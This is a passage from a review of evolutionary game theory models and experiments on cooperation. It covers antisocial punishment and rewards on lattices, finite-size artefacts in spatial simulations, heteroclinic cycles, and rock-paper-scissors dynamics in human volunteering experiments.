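Punishment protects all three strategies equally well, so cooperators lose their special advantage. Cooperators who punish defectors resist defectors, defectors who punish loners resist loners, and loners who punish cooperators resist cooperators. The cycle can therefore stall at any of its three stages. Across the parameter sets, an average of 40% of players punished cooperators, 41% punished defectors and 37% punished loners.

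Cooperation did best when punishment was weak. In the sets where cooperators made up more than 65% of the population, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall. Those sets also had productive public goods.

Loners did most of the punishing of cooperators in this model, even though they had left the game. Hauser, Nowak and Rand report in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* that García and Traulsen showed in 2012 that selection favours cooperation again if loners can neither punish nor be punished. Hauser and colleagues found that this no longer holds when mutations are common. Rand and Nowak's compulsory game has no loners, and defectors who punished cooperators were always the most common strategy in it.

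Frequent mutations also remove the benefit of punishment more directly. If only cooperators can punish, mutations keep supplying punishers, so defectors do badly. If everybody can punish, mutations produce as many punishers of cooperators as of defectors, and the fines cancel out. In the limit of very frequent mutation, Hauser and colleagues obtained the same formula for the cooperators' advantage as in a game without punishment.

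### Small groups do not remove the problem

Some researchers expected that dividing the population into groups would favour punishers who cooperate. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) tests this in a model where groups form at random, grow according to their members' payoffs, and then disperse and mix. A cooperator bears a cost c and adds b/n to the payoff of every member of its group of n, itself included. A punisher bears a cost of γ times the share of the group it punishes, and a victim loses β times the share of the group that punishes it.

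Suppose that the only strategies are peer punishers and antisocial punishers, who defect and fine cooperators. If groups disperse after every generation, these payoffs imply that peer punishers spread only if their share of the population exceeds

1/2 + (nc − b) / [2(n − 1)(β + γ)]

With the values b = 0.9, c = 0.1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 that Powers and colleagues used, this share is 55% in groups of 20 and 36% in groups of four. Without punishment, cooperators would win from any starting share in groups of fewer than nine, because each would get back more than c from its own contribution. Antisocial punishment therefore creates a barrier to cooperation even in these small groups. In their wider study, Powers and colleagues found that it can block cooperation across a range of group sizes and dispersal rates.

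In earlier models of spatially structured populations, punishment and cooperation could evolve together. Nakamaru, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*, found that punishment no longer promoted cooperation in such populations once players could also punish cooperators. Hauser and colleagues describe the model as a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, in which cooperative mutants could not invade a population of defectors.

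### Antisocial punishers on the square lattice

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, reached a more favourable result with the public goods game. They placed plain cooperators (C), plain defectors (D), peer punishers (P) and antisocial punishers (A) on the square lattice, with the same group size and noise as in the earlier punishment models. In the same notation, the payoffs are

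Π_C = r(N_C + N_P + 1)/5 − 1 − βN_A/4

Π_D = r(N_C + N_P)/5 − βN_P/4

Π_P = Π_C − γ(N_D + N_A)/4

Π_A = Π_D − γ(N_C + N_P)/4

The fine β and the cost γ are the same for both kinds of punisher, so neither has a built-in advantage.

At r = 3.8, where cooperators can survive without punishment, antisocial punishers have little effect. With γ = 0.4, plain cooperators and defectors coexist until the fine β reaches 0.229. Peer punishers then abruptly replace the plain cooperators, through the same indirect territorial competition as in the model without antisocial punishers. They eliminate the defectors when β reaches 0.361.

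Antisocial punishers survive only in a tiny parameter region where the cost of punishing, γ, is very low. At γ = 0.02, they abruptly replace the plain defectors when the fine β reaches 0.284, and they coexist with peer punishers over a narrow range of fines. As the fine rises, the peer punishers' share dips slightly and then recovers to 100%.

### Why peer punishers lose a two-strategy contest

At r = 3.0, cooperators need punishment to survive. Szolnoki and Perc first let peer punishers and antisocial punishers compete alone, and the peer punishers died out at every fine and every cost.

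The payoffs help to explain this. When only P and A are present, each fines the other and pays to do so, so β and γ affect the payoffs only through their sum. On a straight border, both sides lose the same amount to fines and costs. The peer punisher's lead is therefore 2.2r − 5 however large the fine, the same as a plain cooperator's lead over a plain defector without punishment.

At r = 3.0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36, summing over each player's five groups gives:

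| Position | Payoffs | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Straight border between P and A | P 3.77, A 2.17 | P |
| A that has replaced one P on the border, and the P beside it | A 4.03, P 1.99 | A |
| Straight border between P and D | P 5.17, D 2.80 | P |
| D that has replaced one P on the border, and the P beside it | D 5.20, P 3.79 | D |
| D and A side by side, both facing P | D 2.80, A 2.17 | D |

Peer punishers earn more than both plain defectors and antisocial punishers along straight borders, but a defector of either kind that breaks into their front row earns more than the punishers beside it. Plain defectors have a smaller advantage in the front row than antisocial punishers do, and they are further behind along straight borders. In the simulations, peer punishers beat plain defectors but lost to antisocial punishers.

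### The protective layer

The last row of the table matters most when all four strategies are present. Next to peer punishers, a plain defector earns 1.75γ more than an antisocial punisher because it exploits the same contributors without paying to fine them. Plain defectors are therefore second-order free-riders on antisocial punishment, just as plain cooperators are on ordinary punishment, but here the free-riding helps cooperation.

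Szolnoki and Perc ran the game with these values (β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36) on a grid 800 players wide, starting from a random mixture. Both kinds of cooperator nearly vanished. One small cluster of peer punishers survived because it happened to lie among plain defectors. The cluster, surrounded by a thin layer of plain defectors, then grew into the territory of the antisocial punishers. After 6,000 steps, only peer punishers remained.

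The layer of plain defectors moves outwards because plain defectors replace antisocial punishers at its outer edge while peer punishers replace plain defectors at its inner edge. The layer also reduces the fines that peer punishers receive. On a straight border, antisocial punishers fine a peer punisher directly opposite them a total of 1.4, but only 0.2 if a single row of plain defectors separates them. Once the antisocial punishers have died out, the peer punishers replace the remaining plain defectors too.

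Szolnoki and Perc tested the layer directly in a second simulation. They placed two blocks of peer punishers on a grid full of antisocial punishers, a large one without a layer and a much smaller one surrounded by a layer of plain defectors. At β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, the large block shrank, while the small one grew and filled the grid within 2,000 steps.

The result does not depend on the Fermi copying rule. Szolnoki and Perc repeated the simulation with the kind of updating Nakamaru and colleagues had used, in which a player's payoff affects its chance of survival. The borders became more ragged and the process slower, but the outcome was the same. They attribute the earlier, less favourable results to grids so small that the few surviving peer punishers easily die out.

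The starting conditions probably matter too. At these values, a single peer punisher surrounded by antisocial punishers earns −7.8, while its neighbours earn 0.62. Surrounded by plain defectors, it earns −3.8 and its neighbours earn 0.8. An isolated mutant therefore has almost no chance of spreading in either case, and Nakamaru and colleagues could be right that cooperators cannot invade an established population of defectors. The protective layer explains how a cluster of peer punishers can win once it exists and has plain defectors around it, but not how the first cluster would form in a population of antisocial punishers.

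### A cycle with a conditional link

When punishment costs less, peer punishers no longer take over completely. At β = 0.52 and γ = 0.065, with r still at 3.0, Szolnoki and Perc found that three strategies persist through a cycle:

- Antisocial punishers beat peer punishers, because r is too low for cooperators to hold their ground.
- Peer punishers beat plain defectors, because they fine them and receive no fines in return.
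- Plain defectors beat antisocial punishers, but only near peer punishers.

The third link depends on contributors being nearby. Without them, antisocial punishers have nobody to fine and earn as much as plain defectors, so the two strategies replace each other at random, as plain cooperators and peer punishers do once the defectors are gone.

Testing strategies in pairs cannot reveal a conditional link of this kind. A researcher who tested only D against A would find no winner and might conclude that no cycle was possible.

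Plain defectors also have only a weak advantage over antisocial punishers at these values. When the two stand side by side facing peer punishers, the plain defector earns only 0.11 more and wins a direct encounter with probability 0.56. Plain defectors became extremely rare in parts of the three-strategy phase, and Szolnoki and Perc used grids 5,400 players wide to keep chance from eliminating a strategy.

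### How to measure an invasion that needs a third party

Researchers usually measure invasion rates by starting with a straight border between two strategies and recording how fast one gains ground. For plain defectors and antisocial punishers, the net rate would be zero. Szolnoki and Perc therefore placed parallel areas of peer punishers and antisocial punishers on the grid, separated by layers of plain defectors five sites wide, and measured how these layers moved while the peer punishers followed behind them.

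This measures the speed of a moving layer more than a fixed property of two strategies. An antisocial punisher loses payoff by fining a peer punisher only if the two are within two steps of each other, so it loses none when five full rows separate them. Plain defectors can gain ground on average only where the layer has become thinner.

With the fine fixed at 0.8, the three rates responded to a higher cost of punishment as follows:

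| Invasion | Effect of a higher cost γ |
|---|---|
| Plain defectors invade antisocial punishers | Faster |
| Peer punishers invade plain defectors | Slower |
| Antisocial punishers invade peer punishers | Slightly slower |

The three-rate formula from the first section makes the peer punishers' share proportional to the first rate and the antisocial punishers' share proportional to the second. A higher cost therefore lowers peer punishers' own payoff but still helps them, because it helps the plain defectors they displace. If the cost rises far enough, the cycle ends and peer punishers take over, whereas antisocial punishers take over if it falls far enough.

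This benefit has an upper limit. If punishing costs too much relative to the fine, both kinds of cooperator die out early and only the two kinds of defector remain. Their numbers then drift until one kind takes over, most often the plain defectors, who are usually more common at that point. The spatial defence against antisocial punishment at r = 3.0 thus requires a cost that is neither very low nor very high and a grid large enough for a cluster of peer punishers to survive the early decline.

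### When defectors reward one another

Defectors can also benefit from rewards. For example, a host may reward a parasitic species along with its useful partners. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* reports that when individuals choose whom to reward, selection usually works against rewarding defectors. Defectors can, however, run a reward fund for their own benefit.

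According to *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* (dos Santos and Peña, 2017), dos Santos (2015) found that antisocial reward funds destroy cooperation unless other mechanisms counteract them. One combination that works is making cooperators better at rewarding and excluding players who do not pay into the fund.

Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, gave cooperators and defectors identical reward funds. Rewarding cooperators each contribute 1 to a fund that only they share, and rewarding defectors do the same with their own fund. Each fund multiplies its contributions by r'. A player gains r' − 1 from its fund if its group contains at least one other player of the same kind, and nothing if it is the only one. The population also included plain cooperators and defectors, but neither could survive when r' was above 1.

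In a well-mixed population, the funds favour whichever side is more common. If x is the share of rewarding cooperators and the rest are rewarding defectors, rewarding cooperators earn more in groups of five when

r/5 − 1 + (r' − 1)[x⁴ − (1 − x)⁴] > 0

The term x⁴ is the probability that a defector is the only defector in its group, and (1 − x)⁴ is the probability that a cooperator is the only cooperator. With r below 5, rewarding cooperators always need to start with more than half the population. At r = 3.8 and r' = 2, they need about 71%.

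On the square lattice, cooperators who reward did not need a majority. The minimum r they needed to survive fell steadily from 3.74 as r' rose. At r = 3.5, raising r' alone moved the population from all rewarding defectors to a mixture, and then to all rewarding cooperators.

The two funds offer the same rewards but affect cooperators and defectors differently. Cooperators need to cluster anyway, while defectors do best when scattered among cooperators, where they receive nothing from their fund. At r = 3.8, a lone rewarding defector among rewarding cooperators earns 15.2, while each neighbour earns 12.48 + 5(r' − 1), which is more once r' exceeds about 1.54. Defectors that cluster collect their rewards but have few cooperators to exploit.

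In simulations that began with a stripe of each strategy, the border broke up almost immediately at r = 3.8 without rewards, and the strategies mixed. At r' = 1.3 they still mixed, but cooperators formed larger clusters. At r' = 2 the border stayed intact, and cooperators advanced until no defectors were left.

To check that clustering was responsible, Szolnoki and Perc randomly rewired some of the lattice's links, so that a defector's neighbours were less likely to be neighbours of one another. At r' = 2, the r needed to stop defectors from taking over completely rose with the share of rewired links. It stayed below 3.74 until about half the links were rewired, and below the well-mixed threshold of 5 even when all of them were rewired.

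### Where the spatial defence fails for rewards

Dos Santos and Peña questioned how general this result is. They derived conditions for many kinds of population structure, assuming that payoffs affect reproduction only weakly and that players differ only slightly in their probability of cooperating. Their measure of structure, κ, increases when players interact with relatives and decreases when they also compete with them. On a large network where each player has four neighbours, κ is about 0.25 under one common updating rule.

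At that value, their conditions for groups of five reduce to

- r > 2.5r' for rewarding cooperation to spread when rare
- r > 2.5(2 − r') for it to resist rewarding defection once established

Without rewards (r' = 1), both conditions reduce to r > 2.5. At r' = 2, the first requires r > 5, which is outside the range of the dilemma, while the second always holds. Larger rewards thus protect cooperation once it is common, but also protect defection from rare cooperators.

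Spatial structure can make it harder for rewarding cooperation to spread when rewards are very large compared with the public good. At r = 1.1 and r' = 8, rewarding cooperation spread in a well-mixed population if players initially cooperated with a probability above 0.61, while on a lattice of 400 players the threshold was 0.63. At r = r' = 4.5, the lattice lowered the threshold from 0.53 to 0.25. The threshold rose at r' = 8 because one more defector in a group can allow an otherwise isolated defector to collect its reward, and this gain can exceed what the group loses from the missing contribution.

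The two studies are compatible on the main point. Szolnoki and Perc started with rewarding cooperators as a quarter of the population, which lets clusters form by chance. Dos Santos and Peña accept that larger rewards help under such conditions, but they dispute that spatial structure is enough when rewarding cooperators are rare.

Szolnoki and Perc identify another limit in their 2017 study. Below a critical synergy factor r, everybody ends up defecting however efficient the reward funds are. Punishment has no such limit, because a heavier fine can make up for a lower r at a given cost.

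The payoffs on a straight border suggest why. Rewarding cooperators and rewarding defectors each gain 4(r' − 1) from their funds there, so the rewards cancel out and cooperators earn less than defectors once r is below about 2.3. The fines of peer punishers and antisocial punishers also cancel out, but the plain defectors in the protective layer do not fine anyone. A peer punisher's payoff exceeds theirs by 2.2r − 5 + 1.75(β − γ), which a large enough fine can make positive at any r. Plain defectors cannot form such a layer in the reward model because they earn less than rewarding defectors and die out.

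### Excluding cooperators

Defectors can also shut cooperators out of the group's benefit. *Antisocial peer exclusion does not eliminate the effectiveness of prosocial peer exclusion* (2024) adds this strategy to a spatial public goods game with ordinary cooperators, ordinary defectors and excluders who target defectors. Antisocial exclusion on its own seriously weakened network reciprocity and reduced cooperation. Excluders who target defectors could still sustain cooperation against it, except when the cost of exclusion was low.

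Cooperation survived through several kinds of cycle. One included plain cooperators and both kinds of excluder, another included plain defectors and both kinds of excluder, and a third included all four strategies. The second has the same strategies as the cycle with antisocial punishment, except that excluders replace punishers.

The failure at low cost also matches the punishment model, where antisocial punishers took over when punishment had a low cost, probably for a similar reason. When excluding cooperators costs little, plain defectors gain almost nothing by leaving exclusion to others, so they cannot displace the antisocial excluders.

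## How can one tell a real cycle from an artefact of the simulation?

Most of the cycles described so far come from simulations. In a simulation, a real cycle may fail to appear because the grid is too small, and chance fluctuations in the strategies' shares may look like a cycle.

### What counts as evidence

Three strategies can coexist without forming a cycle, as defectors, punishing defectors and punishing cooperators did in the model of tax-funded punishment. The coexistence can also be temporary. Perc and colleagues point out that when players differ permanently, for instance in how a group divides its public good, a losing strategy can survive for a very long time in patches that favour it. Its share then shrinks so slowly that even a very long run may not reach the final state.

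The shares of the strategies can also be too little to tell which cycle is running. In the pool-punishment model, defectors (D), plain cooperators (C) and pool punishers (O) can form an ordinary cycle, or the cycle can run among C, D and a mixture of D and O. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc could not locate the change between these cycles from the shares or from how often any two strategies were neighbours. They could see it only in snapshots of the grid.

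Successive snapshots show whether each strategy keeps moving into the territory of the one it beats. Where the territories of three strategies meet, all three borders rotate around the meeting point in the same direction and wind into a spiral. The shape of a border is also informative. When the fee for pool punishment is low, defectors have fairly smooth borders with both other strategies, but the border between cooperators and punishers is ragged because the cooperators' advantage there is tiny.

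Counting switches is more precise, because a cycle requires a net invasion rate clearly above zero at every step of the loop. Researchers also measure how fast a straight border between two strategies moves. As antisocial punishment showed, such tests can miss an invasion that occurs only when a third strategy is nearby. They also cannot show that all three strategies will survive long enough to meet.

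### One set of parameters, two outcomes

Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc give a clear demonstration of that last problem at r = 2, with a fee of γ = 0.1 and a fine of β = 0.79. At these values, all three links of the loop are present:

| Encounter | Payoffs | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Straight border between O and D | O 1.7, D −0.36 | O |
| Straight border between D and C | D 2.8, C 2.2 | D |
| C and O in the same position | C earns 0.5 more | C |

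They ran the game three times on a grid of 390 by 390 players:

- In the first run, every player started with a random strategy. After 1,000 steps, only pool punishers remained.
- In the second run, each strategy started in large blocks, arranged so that every possible border and corner was present. All three strategies survived, and the grid was cycling steadily after 3,750 steps.
- In the third run, the two outcomes started side by side. The cycle had taken over the punishers' territory after 1,600 steps.

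The cycle is therefore the stable outcome at these parameters, and the punisher population in the first run is a finite-size effect. A random start also leads to the cycle, but only on grids more than 1,500 players wide, which hold about 15 times as many players.

Grid size matters because the cycle takes time to form. At r = 2, cooperators alone cannot survive among defectors, so they die out unless some are next to punishers when the defectors reach them. On a large grid, some cooperators end up next to punishers by chance, and the cycle spreads from there. On a small grid, only outcomes that form quickly have a chance of appearing.

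Perc and colleagues reject the common justification that random starts give every strategy the same chance. A random start gives every strategy the same amount of space, but some strategies can survive only as part of a mixture, which has to form first. They add that social movements usually begin locally among like-minded people, so a random start is perhaps the least natural way to study human cooperation.

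A small-grid outcome is an artefact only if the question is about very large populations. A real population may be small, and then that outcome may be the relevant one. Park, Chen and Szolnoki (2023) make this point in *Competition of alliances in a cyclically dominant eight-species population* and recommend considering a system's actual size when predicting its behaviour.

### Letting the solutions compete

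Because players only copy existing strategies, any state that can persist without some of the strategies is also a possible state of the full game. Three strategies have seven subsets and four have fifteen, so there are many candidates, called subsystem solutions. The following procedure finds the most stable one:

1. Find the long-run state of every subset of strategies at the chosen parameters.
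2. Give each of these solutions its own large area of the grid and block copying across the borders until each has settled into its usual shares and spatial pattern.
3. Open the borders and see which way they move on average. The solution that gains ground is the more stable of the two.
4. Repeat this for every pair of solutions. A grid divided into large boxes can test many pairs at once.

Perc (2017) argues in *Stability of subsystem solutions in agent-based models* that only a complete comparison of this kind shows whether a simulated outcome holds for large systems, and that the second step is crucial. A mixture that has not yet formed its pattern may lose to a solution it would otherwise beat.

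The example in the first section, where a mixture of three strategies wins at r = 2.80 and a mixture of four at r = 2.81, comes from such a test. The game included tolerant players, who cooperate or abstain depending on how many defectors are in the group. Perc and colleagues put one mixture on each half of a grid 2,400 players wide and opened the border after 20,000 steps. Before then, the two halves looked much the same at both values of r. Each mixture is stable on its own at both, so watching one alone would not have revealed the transition.

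According to *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016), a random start may miss the most stable solution even on a grid 6,000 players wide. A random start can also miss the cycle that includes the mixture of D and O. Prepared starts also need enough space, because a cycle with wide swings can lose a strategy before its pattern has formed, and clusters of excluders must exceed a critical size before they can grow.

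### Repeated runs and larger grids

Repeating a simulation is a simple way to detect a finite-size effect, as long as the results are not averaged too early. Park and colleagues simulated eight species that invade one another in several overlapping loops on a 100 by 100 grid. They ran the model 100 times at each parameter setting, and the number of surviving species often differed between runs at the same setting.

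In one case, a species' average share over many runs was 0.063, but no single run ended with that share. In most runs, the species either died out or held a quarter of the grid. This ambiguity disappeared on larger grids.

Park and colleagues also compared simulations started from a random state, from two prepared halves, and from random patches. All three led to the same solution on a large enough grid, but the size needed could differ greatly between them. Random patches worked on relatively small grids because they contained every kind of border from the beginning.

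*GPU Acceleration for Faster Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Game Systems* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulations of five species that each beat two others. One species died out within 55,000 steps and only three were left after 100,000, although the rules were the same for all five. On a larger grid of 3,200 by 3,200, the patterns looked very different, so the earlier extinctions were probably due to a lack of space.

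Games with only two strategies are often less sensitive to the starting pattern and grid size. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026), cooperators and defectors reached the same final state from two different starting patterns in each of four types of game, and the level of cooperation was the same on different grid sizes.

Larger grids also help to distinguish real population-wide oscillations from chance fluctuations. In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025), cooperation swung strongly near a transition point on a 100 by 100 grid, but hardly at all on a 300 by 300 grid. Clusters of players have a typical size, so a small grid holds only a few of them and their changes do not average out. The position of the transition and the average level of cooperation were the same on all four grid sizes tested, so only the swings were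 a finite-size effect.

According to the 2014 review by Szolnoki and colleagues, the strategies' shares in a rock-paper-scissors game keep oscillating even on very large networks if some links connect distant players. These links bring the cycles in different regions into step. With enough of them, the oscillations become so wide that the population always loses strategies.

### Three kinds of cycle without space

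The equations for well-mixed populations allow three kinds of cycle. The review by Szolnoki and colleagues shows all three in one model, where the winner of an encounter either takes over the loser's site or removes the loser and leaves the site empty. Removals happen at rate p, and individuals reproduce into empty sites at rate q.

| Rules | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Takeover only | Closed orbits, whose size depends on the starting shares |
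| Removal, without mutation | Heteroclinic cycle, in which each species dominates for ever longer |
| Removal, with rare mutation | Limit cycle, a single loop that the population approaches from different starts |

The limit cycle appears only if the mutation rate is below pq/(6(p + 3q)), which is 1/24, or about 4%, when p = q = 1. At higher rates, the three shares settle at one third each.

Traulsen and Hauert warn that closed orbits are difficult to calculate accurately. If a program follows a curved path in short straight steps, each step ends slightly outside the orbit, so the closed orbit appears as a widening spiral. The opposite mistake is to report a limit cycle because a slowly widening path looks closed over a limited time. This probably happened with the models of early exclusion and adaptive punishment.

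A limit cycle in a simulation with three strategies can be checked mathematically. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, by Chad Topaz, uses the known result that the replicator equation cannot have a limit cycle when three strategies earn fixed payoffs from meetings between pairs. It can have one when there are four or more strategies.

### Why heteroclinic cycles end in finite populations

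Topaz's model is an example of a heteroclinic cycle. It has three strategies:

- Defenders of democratic institutions oppose politicians who break norms.
- Disruptors break the norms.
- The non-punishing public spares the disruptors and penalizes defenders who confront them.

Defenders beat disruptors, the public beats defenders because it avoids the burden of defending, and disruptors beat the public. Topaz assumes that the people who spare norm-breakers also penalize defenders, but nobody has tested this directly.

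Each strategy dominates for longer than the one before because its successor first has to recover from low numbers. While nearly everyone is a defender, the few remaining disruptors become rarer. The longer this lasts, the longer disruptors take to grow back and take over once nearly everyone has joined the public. If disruptors decline twice as fast as they later grow, the public dominates for twice as long as the defenders did. If the same is true at every stage, each strategy dominates for eight times as long in the next round.

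In an infinite population, a strategy can recover from any share, however small. In a population of 1,000, the smallest possible share is one in 1,000, and a strategy disappears for good when its last user switches. A strategy's minimum share falls with each cycle, so it soon drops below this limit.

In Topaz's simulations, the median time to losing a strategy was 28 units with 1,000 people and 66 with 100,000. With 1,000 people, each person had only about a hundred opportunities to switch in that time, and disruptors resurged at most once in 77% of runs. With 100,000 people, the median number of resurgences was two.

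The non-punishing public usually disappeared first, in 74% of runs with 1,000 people and 89% with 100,000. In a population of disruptors, the public declines at a rate of 3 while defenders grow at a rate of 0.5. Defenders need about 8 units of time to grow from 0.1% to 5%, and by then the public's share has shrunk more than a billionfold. Once the public is gone, defenders usually take over.

The average time until a strategy is lost depends on the type of cycle:

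| Behaviour in an infinite population | How the time grows with population size N |
|---|---|
| Heteroclinic cycle | In proportion to log N |
| Closed orbits | In proportion to N |
| Steady mixture | Exponentially |

Topaz's results fit the logarithm much better than the time proportional to N that the 2014 review also gives for heteroclinic cycles. A population 100 times as large lasted little more than twice as long.

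A small population can lose even a steady mixture of strategies. For a rock-paper-scissors game in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses s, Traulsen and Hauert give the critical population size as N = 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)), where w is the strength of selection and s is below 1. With s = 0.8 and w = 0.5, N is 422. On average, the strategies' shares drift towards the balanced point in populations above the critical size and away from it in smaller ones.

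Mutation or newcomers can keep a cycle going by bringing back lost strategies. In Topaz's model, each update had a small probability of producing a random strategy. With 1,000 people, disruptors resurged every 24 units of time when that probability was one in 1,000, and every 519 units when it was one in 100,000. However, any finite population with such random changes eventually returns to every possible combination of shares, whatever the payoffs, so repeated returns are not enough to show a heteroclinic cycle.

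### What the mathematics can confirm

A cycle is more convincing if it also follows from equations. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) derives a replicator equation for group games with any number of strategies in an infinite population where everyone has k neighbours. The derivation uses pair approximation and assumes that payoffs barely influence copying (weak selection).

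Under weak selection, clusters form through random copying alone. If each player has four neighbours, the probability that a neighbour uses the same strategy as the player is 1/3 + 2x/3, where x is the strategy's share of the population. Even when a strategy is very rare, on average about a third of the neighbours of a player using it therefore use it too, which helps punishers spread among defectors.

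For pool punishment, Wang and colleagues found a cycle of defectors, cooperators and pool punishers when the fine exceeds

β* = (k + 1)/2 × (1 − r/(k + 1) + γ)

In a well-mixed population, a few pool punishers cannot spread among defectors however large the fine, so this cycle does not form. With peer punishment, a large enough fine eliminates the defectors and leaves a mixture of cooperators and punishers that does not cycle. Both results match the simulations.

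The theory and the simulations disagree on the thresholds. At r = 2 and γ = 0.1 with four neighbours, the theoretical β* is 1.75, so the theory predicts that only defectors survive at the fine of 0.79 used in the demonstration above. In the simulations, the three strategies cycle at that fine. In the theory, cooperators without punishers also gain no advantage from the lattice and need r > 5 under this copying rule, compared with 3.74 in simulations at ordinary noise. Weak selection evidently leaves out much of the benefit of clustering, so the theory supports the existence of the cycle but not its position in the phase diagram.

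The equation and the lattice simulations may also differ in the type of cycle. At r = 3, γ = 0.7 and β = 5, the equation implies that rare punishers among defectors grow at a rate proportional to 0.9, while rare defectors among punishers decline at a rate proportional to 3.9. The other two links in the cycle have equal rates in both directions. By the test from the first section, the swings keep widening once they are large, as in a heteroclinic cycle. In the lattice simulations, the shares are steady.

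### How far the findings hold under other conditions

The evidence that a cycle survives changes to the model is uneven:

| Change to the model | Checked | Hardly checked |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Loners, exiters, peer punishers and excluders on random networks | Pool punishment and rewards on other networks |
| Group size | Peer punishment in groups of up to 25 | Pool punishment, rewards and exclusion on lattices with groups other than five |
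| Noise | The game with only cooperators and defectors | Most cycles, which researchers simulated at a single noise level |
| Mutation | Individual solutions and peer punishment | Most other lattice cycles |
| Updating rule | Loners in well-mixed populations, antisocial punishers on the lattice | Rules without copying |

Changing the network often affects whether a cycle lasts, even when the same strategies beat one another. Cycles with loners or exiters kept all their strategies on the lattice but lost some on some random networks. The 2014 review describes a rock-paper-scissors model in which a player who is invaded may cut the link to the invader. As this becomes more likely, the strategies' shares change from steady to oscillating, then strategies die out, and finally the shares are steady again. Differences in the number of neighbours, however, can help the three strategies coexist.

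Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc expected their results for pool punishment to hold on other networks and for other group sizes, based on earlier studies of the public goods game, but did not test this. The weak-selection theory partly supports them, because in it the cycle exists for any number of neighbours above two but needs heavier fines in larger groups. With r = 3 and γ = 0.1, the threshold fine is 1.25 for groups of five, 2.35 for groups of seven and 3.45 for groups of nine.

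The case for using a single noise level is also indirect. In the two-strategy public goods game, cooperators and defectors coexist over a range of r even as the noise goes to zero, so Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc consider K = 0.5 typical of low noise. The simulations also settle quickly at that value. This does not show that cycles between three strategies behave the same way at other noise levels.

Even after one strategy has taken over the grid, mutation can lead to its replacement. Perc and colleagues note that, at low enough r, the offspring of a single defector can take over a uniform population of cooperators or pool punishers. A sufficiently large block of punishers can in turn take the whole grid from defectors. Rare mutations might therefore produce a series of complete takeovers on a small grid, while the same parameters give steady coexistence on a large one.

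The most important gap probably concerns the updating rule. Nearly all the lattice studies assume that players copy neighbours. Perc and colleagues describe an alternative, the logit rule, in which a player compares its payoff with what it would earn in the same place using another randomly chosen strategy. They say that researchers have seldom applied this rule to the public goods game. The rule prevents strategies from dying out permanently, which removes one source of finite-size effects, but it could also break the cycle.

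At the parameters of the demonstration, a defector on a straight border earns 2.06 less than the pool punisher facing it, so it usually copies the punisher. Under the logit rule, the defector would instead compare its payoff with what it would earn as a punisher in its own position. Switching would lower its payoff by 0.34, so it would be more likely to stay a defector, and the link of the cycle in which punishers beat defectors could fail.

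## Do people in experiments cycle between strategies?

Simulated players cycle because of the copying rule they follow. *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) tested whether people, in this case 280 biology students, also follow the loners' cycle.

### The volunteering experiment

The students played in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six of the 14, and each of the six chose anonymously between a sure €1.25 and the public goods game. Those who joined the game then decided whether to contribute €1.25, without knowing how many others had joined. The pool grew by a factor of 3.6, and everyone who had joined shared it equally. Anybody who joined alone received the sure €1.25 instead. In the models' notation, r is 3.6 and σ is 1.

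*Human Cooperative Behavior*, Semmann's doctoral thesis (2003), describes how the team staged the first seven rounds. The public screen showed invented decisions that made most players look like loners in six groups, cooperators in eight and defectors in six. In round eight, the students' real choices followed the predicted order. Cooperation was most frequent after the staged loners, defection after the staged cooperators, and staying out after the staged defectors.

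For the other 50 rounds, the screen showed the real decisions. The team looked for cases where the most frequent strategy changed from one round to the next. Across the 20 groups, these changes followed the direction the cycle predicts significantly more often than the alternative. Like counting switches in simulations, this tests the direction of change and not only the mixture of strategies. The six players changed from round to round, which adds noise to the count but should not favour either direction.

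The team also lined up the groups at the round where a strategy first reached its peak, then averaged the next nine rounds. The other two strategies rose in the predicted order. This is weaker evidence than the count because any strategy's share tends to fall after its peak, so only the order of the other two is informative.

The averages came close to the theory, but there were too few loners:

| Quantity | Predicted | Observed |
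|---|---|---|
| Loners among all choices | At least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Average earnings of a defector | €1.25 | €1.46 |
| Average earnings of a cooperator | €1.25 | €1.32 |

With 33% loners, four of the six players took part on average. A contributed euro then returned 90 cents to its giver, so abstention weakened the dilemma but did not remove it. At this share of loners, the formula F(z) for a defector's advantage gives 14 cents, the same as the observed gap between defectors' and cooperators' earnings. The payoffs therefore matched the model, but the students stayed out less often than it predicts, even though staying out earned the least.

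Group composition also changed every round, which Stock and colleagues consider necessary for the cycle.

Perc and colleagues warn about a common weakness of such experiments. If the payoffs copy those of a model, participants can work out which choices are profitable and behave as predicted for that reason alone. Semmann's students could see that contributing is profitable in a small group and that staying out is profitable among defectors. The experiment is good evidence that people cycle under these incentives, but much weaker evidence that volunteering sustains cooperation in daily life or that people switch strategies by copying others.

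### A cycle without copying

*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) suggests how people switch strategies. In the experiment, 60 populations of six students played 300 rounds each, and a computer paired the students at random every round. A win paid between 1.1 and 100 depending on the population, a tie paid 1 and a loss paid nothing.

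Over the whole experiment, the players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, much as if they had chosen at random. But the populations drifted slowly from a slight excess of rock to a slight excess of paper, then of scissors, and back to rock. A full cycle took between 32 and 56 rounds on average. The speed did not depend significantly on the payoff for winning, and the cycling did not fade in the second half. In theory, the shares should settle at one third each when a win pays more than 2.

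Winners tended to repeat their choice. When a win paid at least 2, losers were most likely to switch to whatever would have beaten their opponent. A rock player who lost to paper would typically move to scissors rather than copy the winner by moving to paper. A model containing only the measured probabilities of these responses closely predicted the speed of the cycle.

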